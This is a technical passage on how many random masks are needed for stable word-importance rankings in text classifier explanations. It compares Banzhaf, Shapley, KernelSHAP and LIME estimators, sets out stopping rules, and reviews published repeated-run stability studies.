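Halving the gap between two words' scores quadruples the number of masks needed to separate them, so the gap matters more than anything else. A word that leads by 0.20 reliably ranks first within about a hundred masks, but words in the middle of the list take far longer to order. If the scores of 20 words were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, neighbours would be about 0.01 apart, and separating any one pair would take about 26,000 masks at s = 0.3. With DIANNA's default of 1,000 masks, the smallest gap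 that reaches two standard errors at p = 0.5 is 0.054. No number of masks will separate words with equal scores, such as two neutral words.

Short texts are an exception. A ten-word text has only 1,024 possible masks, and running the classifier once on each leaves no sampling error.

### Reusing masks or sampling word orders

Random masking uses every forward pass to estimate every word's score. The main alternative estimates Shapley values by adding words back to an empty text in random orders. Each order gives one measurement per word and takes about one forward pass per word.

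Each measurement in this second design is a direct effect of the word, which usually varies less than the outputs do. Let t be the standard deviation of a word's effect across orders. With a budget of B forward passes and a text of n words, the user can afford B/n orders, so the variance of the word's estimate is nt²/B. Mask reuse gives 4s²/B for the same budget. Reuse is therefore cheaper when

n > 4s² / t²

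With s = 0.3 and t = 0.1, the two designs have equal standard errors when the text is 36 words long. With 1,200 passes, a 20-word text gets a standard error of 0.017 from reuse and 0.013 from word orders. At 100 words, reuse still gives 0.017, but 1,200 passes cover only 12 word orders, and their standard error rises to 0.029. For a word whose effect varies more, with t = 0.2, the standard errors are equal at 9 words. A word that never changes the output has t = 0 and gets a score of exactly zero from word orders, while random masking gives it the same noise as any other word.

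For Banzhaf values, the counterpart to sampling word orders is to run pairs of masked texts that differ only in the word of interest. Each pair takes two passes and helps estimate only one word's score, so reusing every masked text for all words needs fewer passes for the same precision once n exceeds 2s²/t², which is 18 words in the same example.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether mask reuse or separate pairs is more accurate. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) scores training examples instead of words, with the trained model's accuracy as the output, but the mathematics is the same. On a synthetic set of ten examples, the error fell much faster with mask reuse than with separate pairs. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse for tree-based models on eight tabular datasets, with a budget of 20 evaluations per feature. On census data with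 14 features, the median squared error, relative to the squared size of the true scores, was 0.012 for separate pairs and 0.048 for reuse.

The formulas account for the second result. If a linear model explains nearly all the variation in the outputs, the squared scores add up to about 4s², and reuse should have a relative squared error of about n/N, which is 1/20 at that budget. Liu and colleagues report median relative squared errors for reuse between 0.037 and 0.055 on all eight datasets. Their models were evidently close to additive, so each feature's effect hardly depended on the others and t was small. Text classifiers that react to negation or repetition have larger t, and reuse should do better on them, although neither paper tests text.

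### Proven bounds

The standard error describes a typical run for one pair of words. Wang and Jia prove a guarantee for all words at once. Mask reuse brings every score within ε of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of masks of order

(1/ε²) × log(n/δ)

Any two words whose true scores differ by at least 2ε then come out in the right order. The corresponding bound for separate pairs requires n times as many evaluations. Wang and Jia also show that any method of estimating Banzhaf values needs at least on the order of 1/ε evaluations to guarantee this accuracy, so methods that need fewer evaluations than plain averaging may exist.

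Their theorem omits the constant. Hoeffding's inequality, which their proof uses, supplies one if the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and each word survives in exactly half of the masks:

N = (2/ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

For 20 words, a gap of 0.05 (so ε = 0.025) and δ = 0.05, the bound is 21,400 masks, almost 19 times the 1,152 in the table. It is larger because it covers all the words together and allows for the widest possible spread of outputs. The bound grows slowly with text length, so a text of 200 words needs 28,800 masks, only a third more.

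*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for word orders. It bounds the sampling error at B√(2 ln(2n/δ) / M) for M random orders, where B limits how far one player can move the output. It also gives a condition for finding the right top K players, based on the gap between ranks K and K + 1. If B is 1 and the error must stay below half of a gap of 0.05, the formula gives 21,400 orders for 20 words. That equals the number of masks above, but each order needs about 20 forward passes. Worst-case bounds always favour reuse because they don't account for how little a word's effect may vary.

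LIME's guarantee is much weaker. For a text with d distinct words, Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the whole list of coefficients comes within ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − η, once the number of samples exceeds a constant times

max(M² d⁹ e^(10/ν²), M d⁵ e^(5/ν²)) × log(8d/η) / ε²

Here M is the largest possible output, 1 for a probability, and ν is the bandwidth. With 30 distinct words, the default bandwidth of 0.25, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the bound is about 5 × 10⁸⁵, although the text has only about a billion possible masks. Even with a very wide bandwidth, which removes the exponential factor, the ninth power leaves a bound of 1.7 × 10¹⁶. Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the bound by at least 512, whereas, for a given s, the standard error of a random-mask score does not depend on the length of the text. Mardaoui and Garreau concede that the required number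 becomes unreasonably large. Their theorem proves that LIME eventually converges, but it is useless for choosing a number of samples.

LIME needs more masks partly because it gives many of them little weight. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, analyse a version for images that flips a fair coin for each part and multiplies the mask's weight by e^(−1/σ²) for each part removed. At σ = 0.25, a mask that removes half of 20 parts has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. They show that a biased coin with keep probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)) gives the same explanation without weights. Using it lowers the power of d, the number of parts, from nine to five in their bound on the number of masks, and removes a factor of 2⁸ᵈ. LIME's default for text loses much less to weighting, with 5,000 samples equivalent to about 3,300 equally weighted ones by the usual formula for effective sample size (the squared sum of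 the weights divided by the sum of their squares).

### Getting more from the same masks

Much of the noise in a random-mask score comes from the other words, as it did for "a" and "film". A linear regression on all the words can correct for this. It converges to the same scores as subtraction, but with a limited number of masks, its error depends only on the variation the linear model doesn't explain. If the model explains a share R² of the variance and there are many more masks than words, the variance of a score falls from about 4s²/N to about 4s²(1 − R²)/N.

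Liu and colleagues turn this into an estimator called Kernel Banzhaf. It codes each word as +½ when present and −½ when hidden, and fits the outputs by least squares. It also draws masks in pairs, where the second mask keeps exactly the words the first one hides. On the census data, its median relative squared error was 0.0006, compared with 0.048 for subtraction.

Pairing works because the two masks have opposite codes, so anything that raises both outputs equally cancels in the fit. This includes the overall average and the balanced part of every two-word interaction. With plain subtraction, however, pairing doubles the variance if the effects of the words are additive, because the second mask of a pair gives the same information as the first.

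The three interchangeable words of praise show both effects. The table gives the number of masks needed for a standard error of 0.01 on the score for "witty" in a long text whose other words are neutral.

| Method | Masks |
|---|---|
| Subtraction | 656 |
| Subtraction, paired masks | 770 |
| Regression | 343 |
| Regression, paired masks | 145 |

Liu and colleagues also prove that with on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(δε) masks, the regression's squared error is at most εγ times the squared size of the true scores, where γ is the ratio of unexplained to explained variation. This bound does not help in choosing N either. The median γ in their experiments was about 100, since the fit has no constant term and the average output counts as unexplained. With that γ, 20 words, a relative squared error of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is four million, more than the number of possible masks.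 The measured errors are far smaller than the bound.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit either a linear model or another model whose scores they can compute exactly, such as an ensemble of decision trees. They then add an estimate of the error in those scores, which they get by applying mask reuse to the differences between the real outputs and the fitted ones. To avoid bias, they divide the masks into ten parts and correct each fitted model using only the part not used to fit it. With 40 evaluations per feature, the mean relative squared error for Banzhaf values was 0.00015 with a linear model and 0.00006 with trees. However, the models being explained were random forests, which trees can approximate easily, so trees may not have the same advantage with a text classifier.

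Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, extend the approach to interactions such as the one between "not" and "good". They confirm that the correction reliably improves scores for single features. For interactions, the correction can add more noise than it removes, so they recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. Plain averaging is also less accurate for interactions. An interaction combines four averages of N/4 outputs each, so its standard error is 4s/√N, and matching the accuracy of a single-word score takes four times as many masks.

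A user who needs only the top few words can reduce the number of forward passes further by concentrating them on words whose order is in doubt. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, note that the average squared error depends only on how much each player's (here, each word's) measurements vary, while finding the top k also depends on how the measurements of different players vary together. If two words are measured in the same contexts, they share much of their error, which cancels when the user compares them. In their experiments, the best methods for estimating all values were not always the best for finding the top k.

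The identity for the difference between two scores shows how to apply this to random masks. A swap test draws a random context from the other words, runs the classifier once with only word i added and once with only word j added, and subtracts the second output from the first. The average of these differences estimates the gap between the two scores at any keep probability. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across contexts, a gap of 0.02 reaches two standard errors after 200 forward passes, compared with 7,200 for ordinary masks at s = 0.3. Each swap test compares only one pair of words, so it is best kept for close calls that matter.

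Averaging random-mask scores over a few fixed keep probabilities approximates the Shapley value with an error that more masks do not remove. For a word of praise, the scores at p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 average 0.139, while the Shapley value is 0.153. *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (Pollmann and Staudacher, 2026) shows that Owen sampling, a published method of this kind, is biased, and proposes unbiased versions that use stratified and importance sampling.

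### Testing a ranking

A standard error for each score is not enough to tell how much of a ranking is reliable. Testing every pair of words would require a correction so strict that it would hide most real differences. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid this by testing whether the top feature really scores higher than the rest, then whether the second scores higher than everything below it, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With probability at least 1 − α, all the ranks that passed are correct, without a correction for the number of tests.

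If all the scores have the same standard error, each test compares a feature with the next one down, using a one-sided test at level α/2. The level is halved because the same data determine which of the two ranks higher. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) traces this rule to Gutmann and Maymin in 1987. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025) extends it to scores with unequal variances, where a noisy feature further down the list may be harder to distinguish from the higher-ranked feature than the next one down is. Random-mask scores have almost equal standard errors, so the next feature down is normally the one to test against.

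The theory assumes independent scores, but random masking computes all of them from the same masks. At p = 0.5, the errors in two words' scores are nearly uncorrelated because the words are masked independently. Some correlation remains if the spread of the outputs depends on which of the two words are present. Goldwasser and Hooker tested their method on KernelSHAP, which also shares its samples, and on separately sampled Shapley values. They explained 30 inputs from each of five tabular datasets 50 times, and the error rate did not exceed α in any of the 60 settings. However, on a credit dataset with 20 features, at α = 0.05, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

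Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ask instead whether a new run would give the same order. This is stricter because the new run has its own error, which doubles the variance, so the observed gap has to be √2 times as large. If the gap is too small, their method multiplies the number of samples by (required z / observed z)², where z is the gap divided by its standard error. For example, if the gap is 1.2 standard errors and the test requires 2.4, the method uses four times as many samples. They also cap the number of samples, since two equally important features would otherwise keep the program running indefinitely.

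### Why stopping at the first significant result fails

Adding masks in batches and stopping as soon as the top word leads by two standard errors increases the risk of declaring a false winner. If two words have the same true score, their observed gap fluctuates around zero as masks accumulate, and each check is another chance for it to exceed the threshold. With an ordinary two-sided 5% test and equal batches, the chance of declaring a false winner is 14% after five checks, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. With no limit on the number of checks, a false winner is certain to appear eventually. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) explains that ordinary p-values lose their guarantee when the decision to stop depends on the data.

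One remedy is a test that stays valid however often the results are checked. Goldwasser and Hooker use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from 1945. It divides the probability of the data if the leader is truly ahead by their probability if it is not, and accepts the lead when this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where β is the accepted risk of missing a real lead. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the threshold is 16. Newer tests often use e-values, which *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines as non-negative quantities whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no real difference. In that case, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5%. Multiplying e-values from independent batches gives another e-value, so evidence can accumulate.

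This freedom makes the order of features harder to confirm. With the sequential test and α = 0.1, Goldwasser and Hooker could confirm which features belonged to the top five, but not their order, for any of their five datasets within the sample budget. Their second algorithm keeps the ordinary test valid by discarding the samples behind an inconclusive comparison and drawing new ones. This suits scores that each have their own samples, but with random masking all the scores share the same masks, so one inconclusive comparison would mean discarding every mask.

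A user can also plan the looks in advance and divide α among them. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), which offers model leaderboard rankings that remain valid under any stopping rule, notes that tests with planned looks require a fixed schedule and a normal approximation. Neither requirement is a problem here, because the user controls the schedule and each average covers hundreds of outputs.

### A stopping procedure

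The following version uses five planned looks and an overall error rate of 5%.

1. If the text has at most about 12 words, run every mask once and skip the remaining steps. The scores then have no sampling error.
2. Before drawing any masks, decide how many top ranks, K, to report. Fix the looks at 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 masks.
3. Draw masks at p = 0.5 up to the next look, keep all the earlier ones, and save every mask with its output.
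4. Compute the scores by subtraction or, if there are many more masks than words, by regression. Rank the words.
5. Divide the gap between the first and second words by s√(8/N). For regression, replace s with the standard deviation of the residuals.
6. If the result is at least 2.58, confirm the first rank and compare the second word with the third in the same way. Continue down the list until a comparison fails or K ranks have passed.
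7. If K ranks have passed, stop. Otherwise go on to the next look.
8. After 8,000 masks, report the ranks that passed at that look and describe the order of the other words as unresolved. If one close pair matters, run a swap test on new masks, with the number of masks fixed beforehand. Its error rate adds to the 5%.

The threshold of 2.58 allows each look an error rate of 1%, halved for the comparison with the runner-up. It requires about 70% more masks than a single test at 1.96. To rank words by absolute size, a reader can use the absolute scores in step 5. The same standard error applies when the two words' scores have opposite signs.

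Suppose that s is 0.3 and the successive gaps between the top four words are 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02. With subtraction, these gaps reach the threshold after about 330, 1,900 and 12,000 masks on average. The first rank will probably pass at the first look and the second at 2,000 or 4,000 masks, while the third will probably remain unresolved. If regression explains 80% of the variance, the third gap reaches the threshold after about 2,400 masks on average, and the third rank will probably pass by 4,000.

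## What repeated runs show about stable rankings

The calculations above depend on the spread of a model's outputs and the gaps between its word scores, which for real classifiers can only be found by experiment. The direct test is to score the same text with the same model several times, changing only the random seed for the masks, and compare the rankings. Researchers have done this for KernelSHAP, Shapley values estimated from sampled word orders, and LIME, mostly on BERT and closely related models. All three methods hide random words, but none computes the plain random-mask score.

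Unlike drawing new masks, retraining changes the model that the scores describe. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) covers retraining. In one experiment on ten-word sentences whose class depended on a single word, explanations agreed almost perfectly across training runs. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the agreement significantly for all but one of the texts compared.

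### Measures of agreement

Spearman's correlation compares the whole order. If d is the difference between a word's ranks in two runs and n is the number of words, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Top-k overlap is the number of words that appear among the k highest in both runs. Two unrelated orders share k²/n of them on average. Rank-biased overlap combines the two ideas. It takes the share of words that the two top-k lists have in common, for every k, and averages these shares with weights that shrink by a factor q at each step down the list:

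RBO = (1 − q) Σ qᵏ⁻¹ × (shared words in the top k) / k

A small q puts nearly all the weight on the first few ranks.

Suppose one run ranks the words of "a slow witty tender gripping film" in the order gripping, witty, tender, slow, film, a, and a second run ranks them witty, gripping, tender, a, film, slow. Spearman's correlation is 0.71, and both runs have the same three words at the top, though in a different order. Rank-biased overlap, rescaled so that identical lists get 1, is 0.72 at q = 0.9 but only 0.47 at q = 0.5, because the runs disagree about the first word and a smaller q gives the top of the list more weight.

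Spearman's correlation can be low even when the most important words keep the same ranks in every run. Suppose a text has 100 words, and the five that matter always rank highest in the same order while the other 95 are ordered randomly. The correlation between runs is then only about 0.14. For a reader who only wants the top five, this ranking is perfectly stable, so it is worth reporting a top-k measure as well.

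### KernelSHAP and word orders on BERT

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough repeated-run test on text for their paper *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. They used 500 Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, which a BERT model classified as positive or negative. They also used 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, for which another BERT model judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They explained every text with five random seeds, replacing masked tokens with the padding token, and averaged the agreement between explanations over all pairs of seeds. The experiments took more than 2,000 hours on an A100 GPU.

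| Method and samples | Yelp: Spearman | Yelp: shared top 5 | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: Spearman | MNLI: shared top 5 | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.5 |
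| Word orders, 25 | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.1 |

With 25 samples, KernelSHAP's rankings were close to random. Two unrelated rankings of a 60-token text would have an average of 0.42 words in common among their top five, and the runs on Yelp had 0.43. With 200 samples, a number often used in the literature, a second run kept about one of the top five words. Even with 8,000 samples, a second run replaced more than one of the top five on Yelp, and about three of the top ten.

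Yang and colleagues call a correlation above 0.40 acceptable, following a guide that labels it moderate, and conclude that reaching it usually takes thousands of forward passes. That threshold is low. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs with a correlation of 0.40 put a random pair of words in the same order 64% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated runs and 82% for runs with a correlation of 0.84.

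The experiment also shows that squared error is a poor guide to stability. On Yelp, the mean squared difference between runs was 0.00 to two decimals for KernelSHAP with 25 samples, even though this was the least stable setting. It rose to 0.82 with 200 samples and fell to 0.01 with 8,000. Squared error depends on the size of the scores, so a method that gives every word a score near zero will have a tiny error even if its ranking is meaningless. The jump at 200 probably comes from the regression, which tends to be most erratic when the number of samples is close to the number of unknown scores.

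### Twenty-five samples can mean thousands of forward passes

The two methods in the last row of the table count samples differently, so the apparent win of 25 samples over 8,000 is misleading. A KernelSHAP sample is one masked text, while a sample in the other method is a complete word order, which takes about one forward pass per token. For a 200-token review, 25 samples therefore take about 5,000 passes. On both datasets, the 25 samples also took longer to run than KernelSHAP's 8,000.

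On MNLI, KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples was as stable as 25 word orders and took less time, although it probably requires several times as many forward passes. MNLI pairs are typically a few dozen tokens long, so 25 orders of a 40-token pair should need about 1,000 passes. At the speed of the KernelSHAP runs, these would take 11 seconds, but the measured time was 128 seconds. The software must have spent time on something else or run more passes than the words require.

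Another comparison by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used scores from 25 word orders as a stand-in for exact Shapley values and checked how well estimates that need less computation matched them. On Yelp, scores from five word orders had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, about the same as KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples (0.70), but five orders need only 750 passes for a 150-token review. The reference may favour word orders somewhat because it comes from the same method.

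The two methods seem to converge on the same ranking. If they estimate the same scores and their errors are independent, the correlation between them should be about the square root of the product of their run-to-run correlations. For KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples, the expected correlation is 0.73 on Yelp and 0.75 on MNLI. The measured values were 0.70 and 0.74, so sampling noise explains nearly all the disagreement. With 200 samples, the measured correlation on Yelp was 0.24, well below the expected 0.37, which suggests that KernelSHAP with few samples also makes errors that recur in every run.

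### Why longer texts are less stable

Yang and colleagues found that, on both datasets, stability had already dropped markedly at 20 tokens and kept falling as texts got longer. They attribute this to single words and short phrases that strongly affect the label. A good estimate needs samples that contain these words and phrases, and the longer the text, the less likely any given phrase is to remain intact in a random sample.

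There is a simpler reason too, which applies to plain random masking. A score's standard error stays at about 2s/√N however long the text is, but the scores themselves shrink as more words share the same total variation. At a keep probability of 0.5, the squared scores of n words add up to 4s²R², where R² is the share of the variation that a linear model explains, so the average squared score is 4s²R²/n. If positive and negative scores roughly balance, comparing this with the error variance of 4s²/N gives

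correlation between two runs ≈ N / (N + n/R²)

With R² = 0.6 and 500 masks, the ordinary correlation between the scores from two runs is 0.94 for a text of 20 words, 0.75 for 100 words and 0.60 for 200 words. To keep the correlation constant, the number of masks has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. Rank correlations will usually be lower, because they give the many nearly neutral words as much weight as the few important ones.

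Scoring larger units can make the ranking for a long text more stable. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) ran KernelSHAP ten times on each text, using film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, with BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both. They measured how much the top quarter of the ranking overlapped between runs. Masking whole sentences instead of tokens raised the median overlap by 12 to 67 percentage points in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

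Much of this gain arises because a review has fewer sentences than tokens, and so fewer possible masks. A review with ten sentences has 1,024 possible masks, fewer than the 2,068 that Zafar and colleagues' setting allowed for it, so a run can cover them all. The gain depends on masking each sentence as a unit. Adding up token scores to get sentence scores often produced rankings that varied more than the token rankings, since the noise in the token scores carries over into the sums.

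### LIME with different numbers of samples

LIME's stability depends on the text as well as the sample count. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran it 100 times on single newsgroup posts. For one post about encryption, the top three words were "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. For posts classified as being about Christianity or atheism, the six selected words could change from run to run. LIME selects words more consistently when a few have large effects than when many have similar small effects.

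In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) varied the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one produced using the default 5,000. They used BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on three sets of texts.

| Texts | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity to default | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (gender bias) | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
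| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| Film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

Changing the number of samples reduced the similarity between explanations by 16 to 28.5% on average. For film reviews, with fewer than about 4,000 samples, even a slight change in the number produced a clearly different explanation. Explanations for short texts were stable with far fewer samples.

The number of samples does not affect the values that LIME's coefficients converge to, so these differences are noise. The masks may not be the only source of this noise, because Burger and colleagues used the ELI5 library's version of LIME, which by default fits its linear model by stochastic gradient descent, processing the samples in random order. They do not determine the cause of the instability.

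They then tested whether small edits could reorder an explanation further. Their program replaced up to a tenth of the words, or up to three in short texts, with near-synonyms. It kept the predicted class the same and did not replace the top-ranked words. In a patient's description that the model classified as peptic ulcers, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place to eleventh.

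The baseline for this experiment is also a repeated-run test, because it explains the unchanged text again. The figures below are for BERT.

| Texts | Samples | Top words compared | Kept after a new run | Kept after edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4,500 | 5 | 83% | 72% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 2,500 | 3 | 85% | 74% |
| Tweets | 1,500 | 2 | 87% | 71% |

Roughly half of the turnover after edits would therefore have happened without them. The remaining effect may also be somewhat inflated, because the program keeps whichever replacement gives the lowest measured similarity and so favours explanations in which the sampling noise happened to be large. Burger and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier attack on LIME, which they say greatly overestimated LIME's instability by using only 500 samples.

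The choice of similarity measure can change the conclusion as much as the number of samples. In the follow-up study *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared explanations of a complaint about heartburn before and after replacing "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked". The similarity was 0.75 by rank-biased overlap with q = 0.5, 0.50 by a measure based on the distance each word moved, and 0.10 by a measure they call Kendall's tau. They define this last measure by counting the positions at which the two lists hold different words, so one word that jumps to the top can push every word below it out of position and bring the similarity close to zero.

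Attacks on the symptom descriptions counted as successful once similarity fell to 50%. They succeeded every time when similarity was measured by Kendall, but only 8% of the time when it was measured by rank-biased overlap with q = 0.9. LIME's own noise was enough to lower the Kendall similarity to that threshold. A claim that a method is unstable therefore needs to state the measure used and its value for two runs on an unchanged text.

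### Predicting the scores instead of sampling them

Yang and colleagues propose to avoid the noise by training a second network to predict the scores. It is a BERT model with one extra linear layer that outputs a number for each token. They train it on 25,000 Yelp reviews and 9,815 MNLI pairs, with scores computed from 25 word orders. After training, the network predicts scores for a new text in one forward pass, without running the classifier on any masked texts.

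This takes under 50 milliseconds, up to 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples and 400 to 600 times faster than with 2,000. Accuracy depends on the task:

| Method | Correlation with 25 word orders, Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Trained predictor | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The predictor does well on reviews, probably because the same words of praise and complaint matter across reviews. It does little better than 200 samples on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, which depends more on how particular words relate.

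The same text now always gets the same scores, but this is not evidence that the scores are accurate. Fixing the random seed would likewise make a result repeatable without reducing its error. Some of the randomness has moved into training. Predictors trained on the same data from different random starting points had a correlation of 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI, while those trained on different random tenths of the data had correlations of only 0.40 and 0.45.

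Producing the training data also takes a long time. Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 reviews were enough for good results. Scoring them at 184 seconds each takes 255 hours, and KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples could explain 27,500 reviews in that time. The predictor only saves time for someone who has at least that many texts to explain with the same classifier. It may also work on related data. A predictor trained on Yelp reached a correlation of about 0.50 on film reviews, compared with 0.46 for KernelSHAP with 100 samples.

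A user can also start from the predicted scores and refine them with a few word orders. On Yelp, this raised the correlation from 0.52 with two orders alone to 0.64. With five orders, the gain was smaller, from 0.69 to 0.71.

### Default sample counts in software

Default sample counts differ severalfold between common libraries, and so does what counts as a sample. For Shapley sampling, the recommended setting in Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, is 25 samples, each of them a word order. The SHAP library, from the inventors of KernelSHAP, uses 2,048 samples plus two per feature. ELI5's *TextExplainer* generates 5,000 distorted texts, as does LIME's own text version. The next table converts these settings into approximate forward passes, treating each word as one feature.

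| Software | Default | Passes for 50 words | Passes for 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIANNA, RISE for text | 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| SHAP, KernelSHAP | 2n + 2,048 masks | 2,148 | 2,448 |
| LIME and ELI5 | 5,000 masks | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Captum, Shapley sampling | 25 word orders | 1,250 | 5,000 |

Only Captum's default number of samples grows in proportion to the length of the text. SHAP's default is close to the 2,000 samples with which KernelSHAP reached a correlation of 0.37 on Yelp reviews. But Yang and colleagues used Captum's implementation of KernelSHAP, and SHAP's own implementation may be more or less stable.

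According to ELI5's documentation, no default number of samples suits every classifier. If a classifier depends only on which words are present, a few hundred samples can be enough. If it uses fragments of words, the user has to mask single characters, and stable results may take hundreds of thousands of samples. In the documentation's example of such a classifier, a linear model fitted to 5,000 samples matched the classifier's decisions on held-out masked texts with a weighted accuracy of 0.56. With 50,000 samples the accuracy was 0.86, but explaining that one text took longer than training the classifier.

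### How far this applies to plain random masking

No published study seems to have repeated plain random masking on text with new seeds, and none seems to have run such a test on the language models of 2025 and 2026. Yang's dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reprints the 2023 results unchanged and still gives BERT-based models as the only ones tested. The sample counts in this section are therefore borrowed from related estimators on older classifiers. (Models that answer at random add a second source of variation, which repeated calls can measure.)

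The original work on images offers little evidence about whether rankings are stable across runs. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for a deeper one. They repeated their evaluation three times and report low standard deviations, but these are for average accuracy over a whole dataset, which can hold steady while the map for a single image changes. They also concede that RISE sometimes produces noisy maps.

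Wang and Jia found that rankings of training examples were more stable with Banzhaf values than with Shapley values or other alternatives. That favours the random-mask score, which converges to the Banzhaf value at p = 0.5. But the noise in their experiment came from retraining the model, not from drawing new masks, and they point out that the result also depends on the estimation method.

The closest test comes from weather forecasting. Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, applied random masking to Aurora, a neural weather model, by blurring random regions of its input maps. They calculated each location's score by regressing the forecast on whether that location was visible. This equals the random-mask score when masks are fully on or off. The average correlation between scores from two independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024.

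The correlations between runs fit the formula N / (N + c), where N is the number of masks and c is a constant for a given model and input. With c = 482, the formula gives 0.68 at 1,024 masks and 0.06 at 32 masks, matching the measured values. The constant will be different for other texts, but it can be estimated in the same way.

Koprolin and colleagues also measured each run's correlation with itself as masks accumulated. It rose from 0.30 to 1.00, presumably ending at 1 because they compared each run with its own final map. A ranking that settles during a single run is therefore misleading, since later averages contain all the earlier masks. A run can look fully converged by this test when a fresh set of masks would correlate with it at only 0.68.

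A user can get an independent comparison without extra forward passes by randomly splitting the masks into two halves and scoring the words on each half. If the two sets of scores correlate at r, the expected correlation between two full runs is 2r / (1 + r). For example, if the halves of a 1,000-mask run correlate at 0.6, a second run of 1,000 masks should correlate with the first at 0.75, and reaching 0.9 would take about 3,000 masks per run.

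The formula tends to overestimate how stable rankings will be when it projects far beyond the number of masks already used. It predicts a rank correlation of 0.88 for KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples on Yelp, based on the correlation of 0.16 with 200 samples, but Yang and colleagues measured 0.63. Its prediction from the 2,000-sample result is much closer, at 0.70. It is safer to repeat the split after each increase in the number of masks, and to check the overlap of the top few words as well as the correlation.

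## Does it matter how a word is removed?

Rankings can agree from run to run and still be misleading, because every run hides words in the same way. Classifiers learn from complete sentences, so a review with half its words missing is out-of-distribution, or unlike their training data. The classifier's output may then reflect the damage to the sentence as much as the loss of any particular word.

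*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) was apparently the first paper to raise this objection for text. In its example, a sentiment classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers the probability to 0.890. Leave-one-out therefore gives the comma a score of 0.089, although the comma doesn't seem to add any praise.

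### How far masked texts are from real ones

In *Sentence-Based Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) made two copies of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, one missing a random sentence and the other missing the same number of randomly chosen words. They measured how far each kind of removal shifted the vectors BERT uses to summarise whole texts, using the Wasserstein distance (the least total movement that turns one cloud of points into another). The distance from the originals was 8.6 for the copies missing random words and 4.1 for those missing a sentence.

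Much milder damage is also detectable. In a second experiment, Rychener and colleagues removed only five words from each text, fewer than one per sentence, and trained a separate classifier to tell the damaged texts' vectors from the intact ones. This worked for BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on texts from four different sources. When they removed a whole sentence instead, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to guessing for every model except RoBERTa. The passages in one of these collections average 138 words, so random masking at a keep probability of 0.5 would remove about 69 words from an average passage, compared with five in this experiment.

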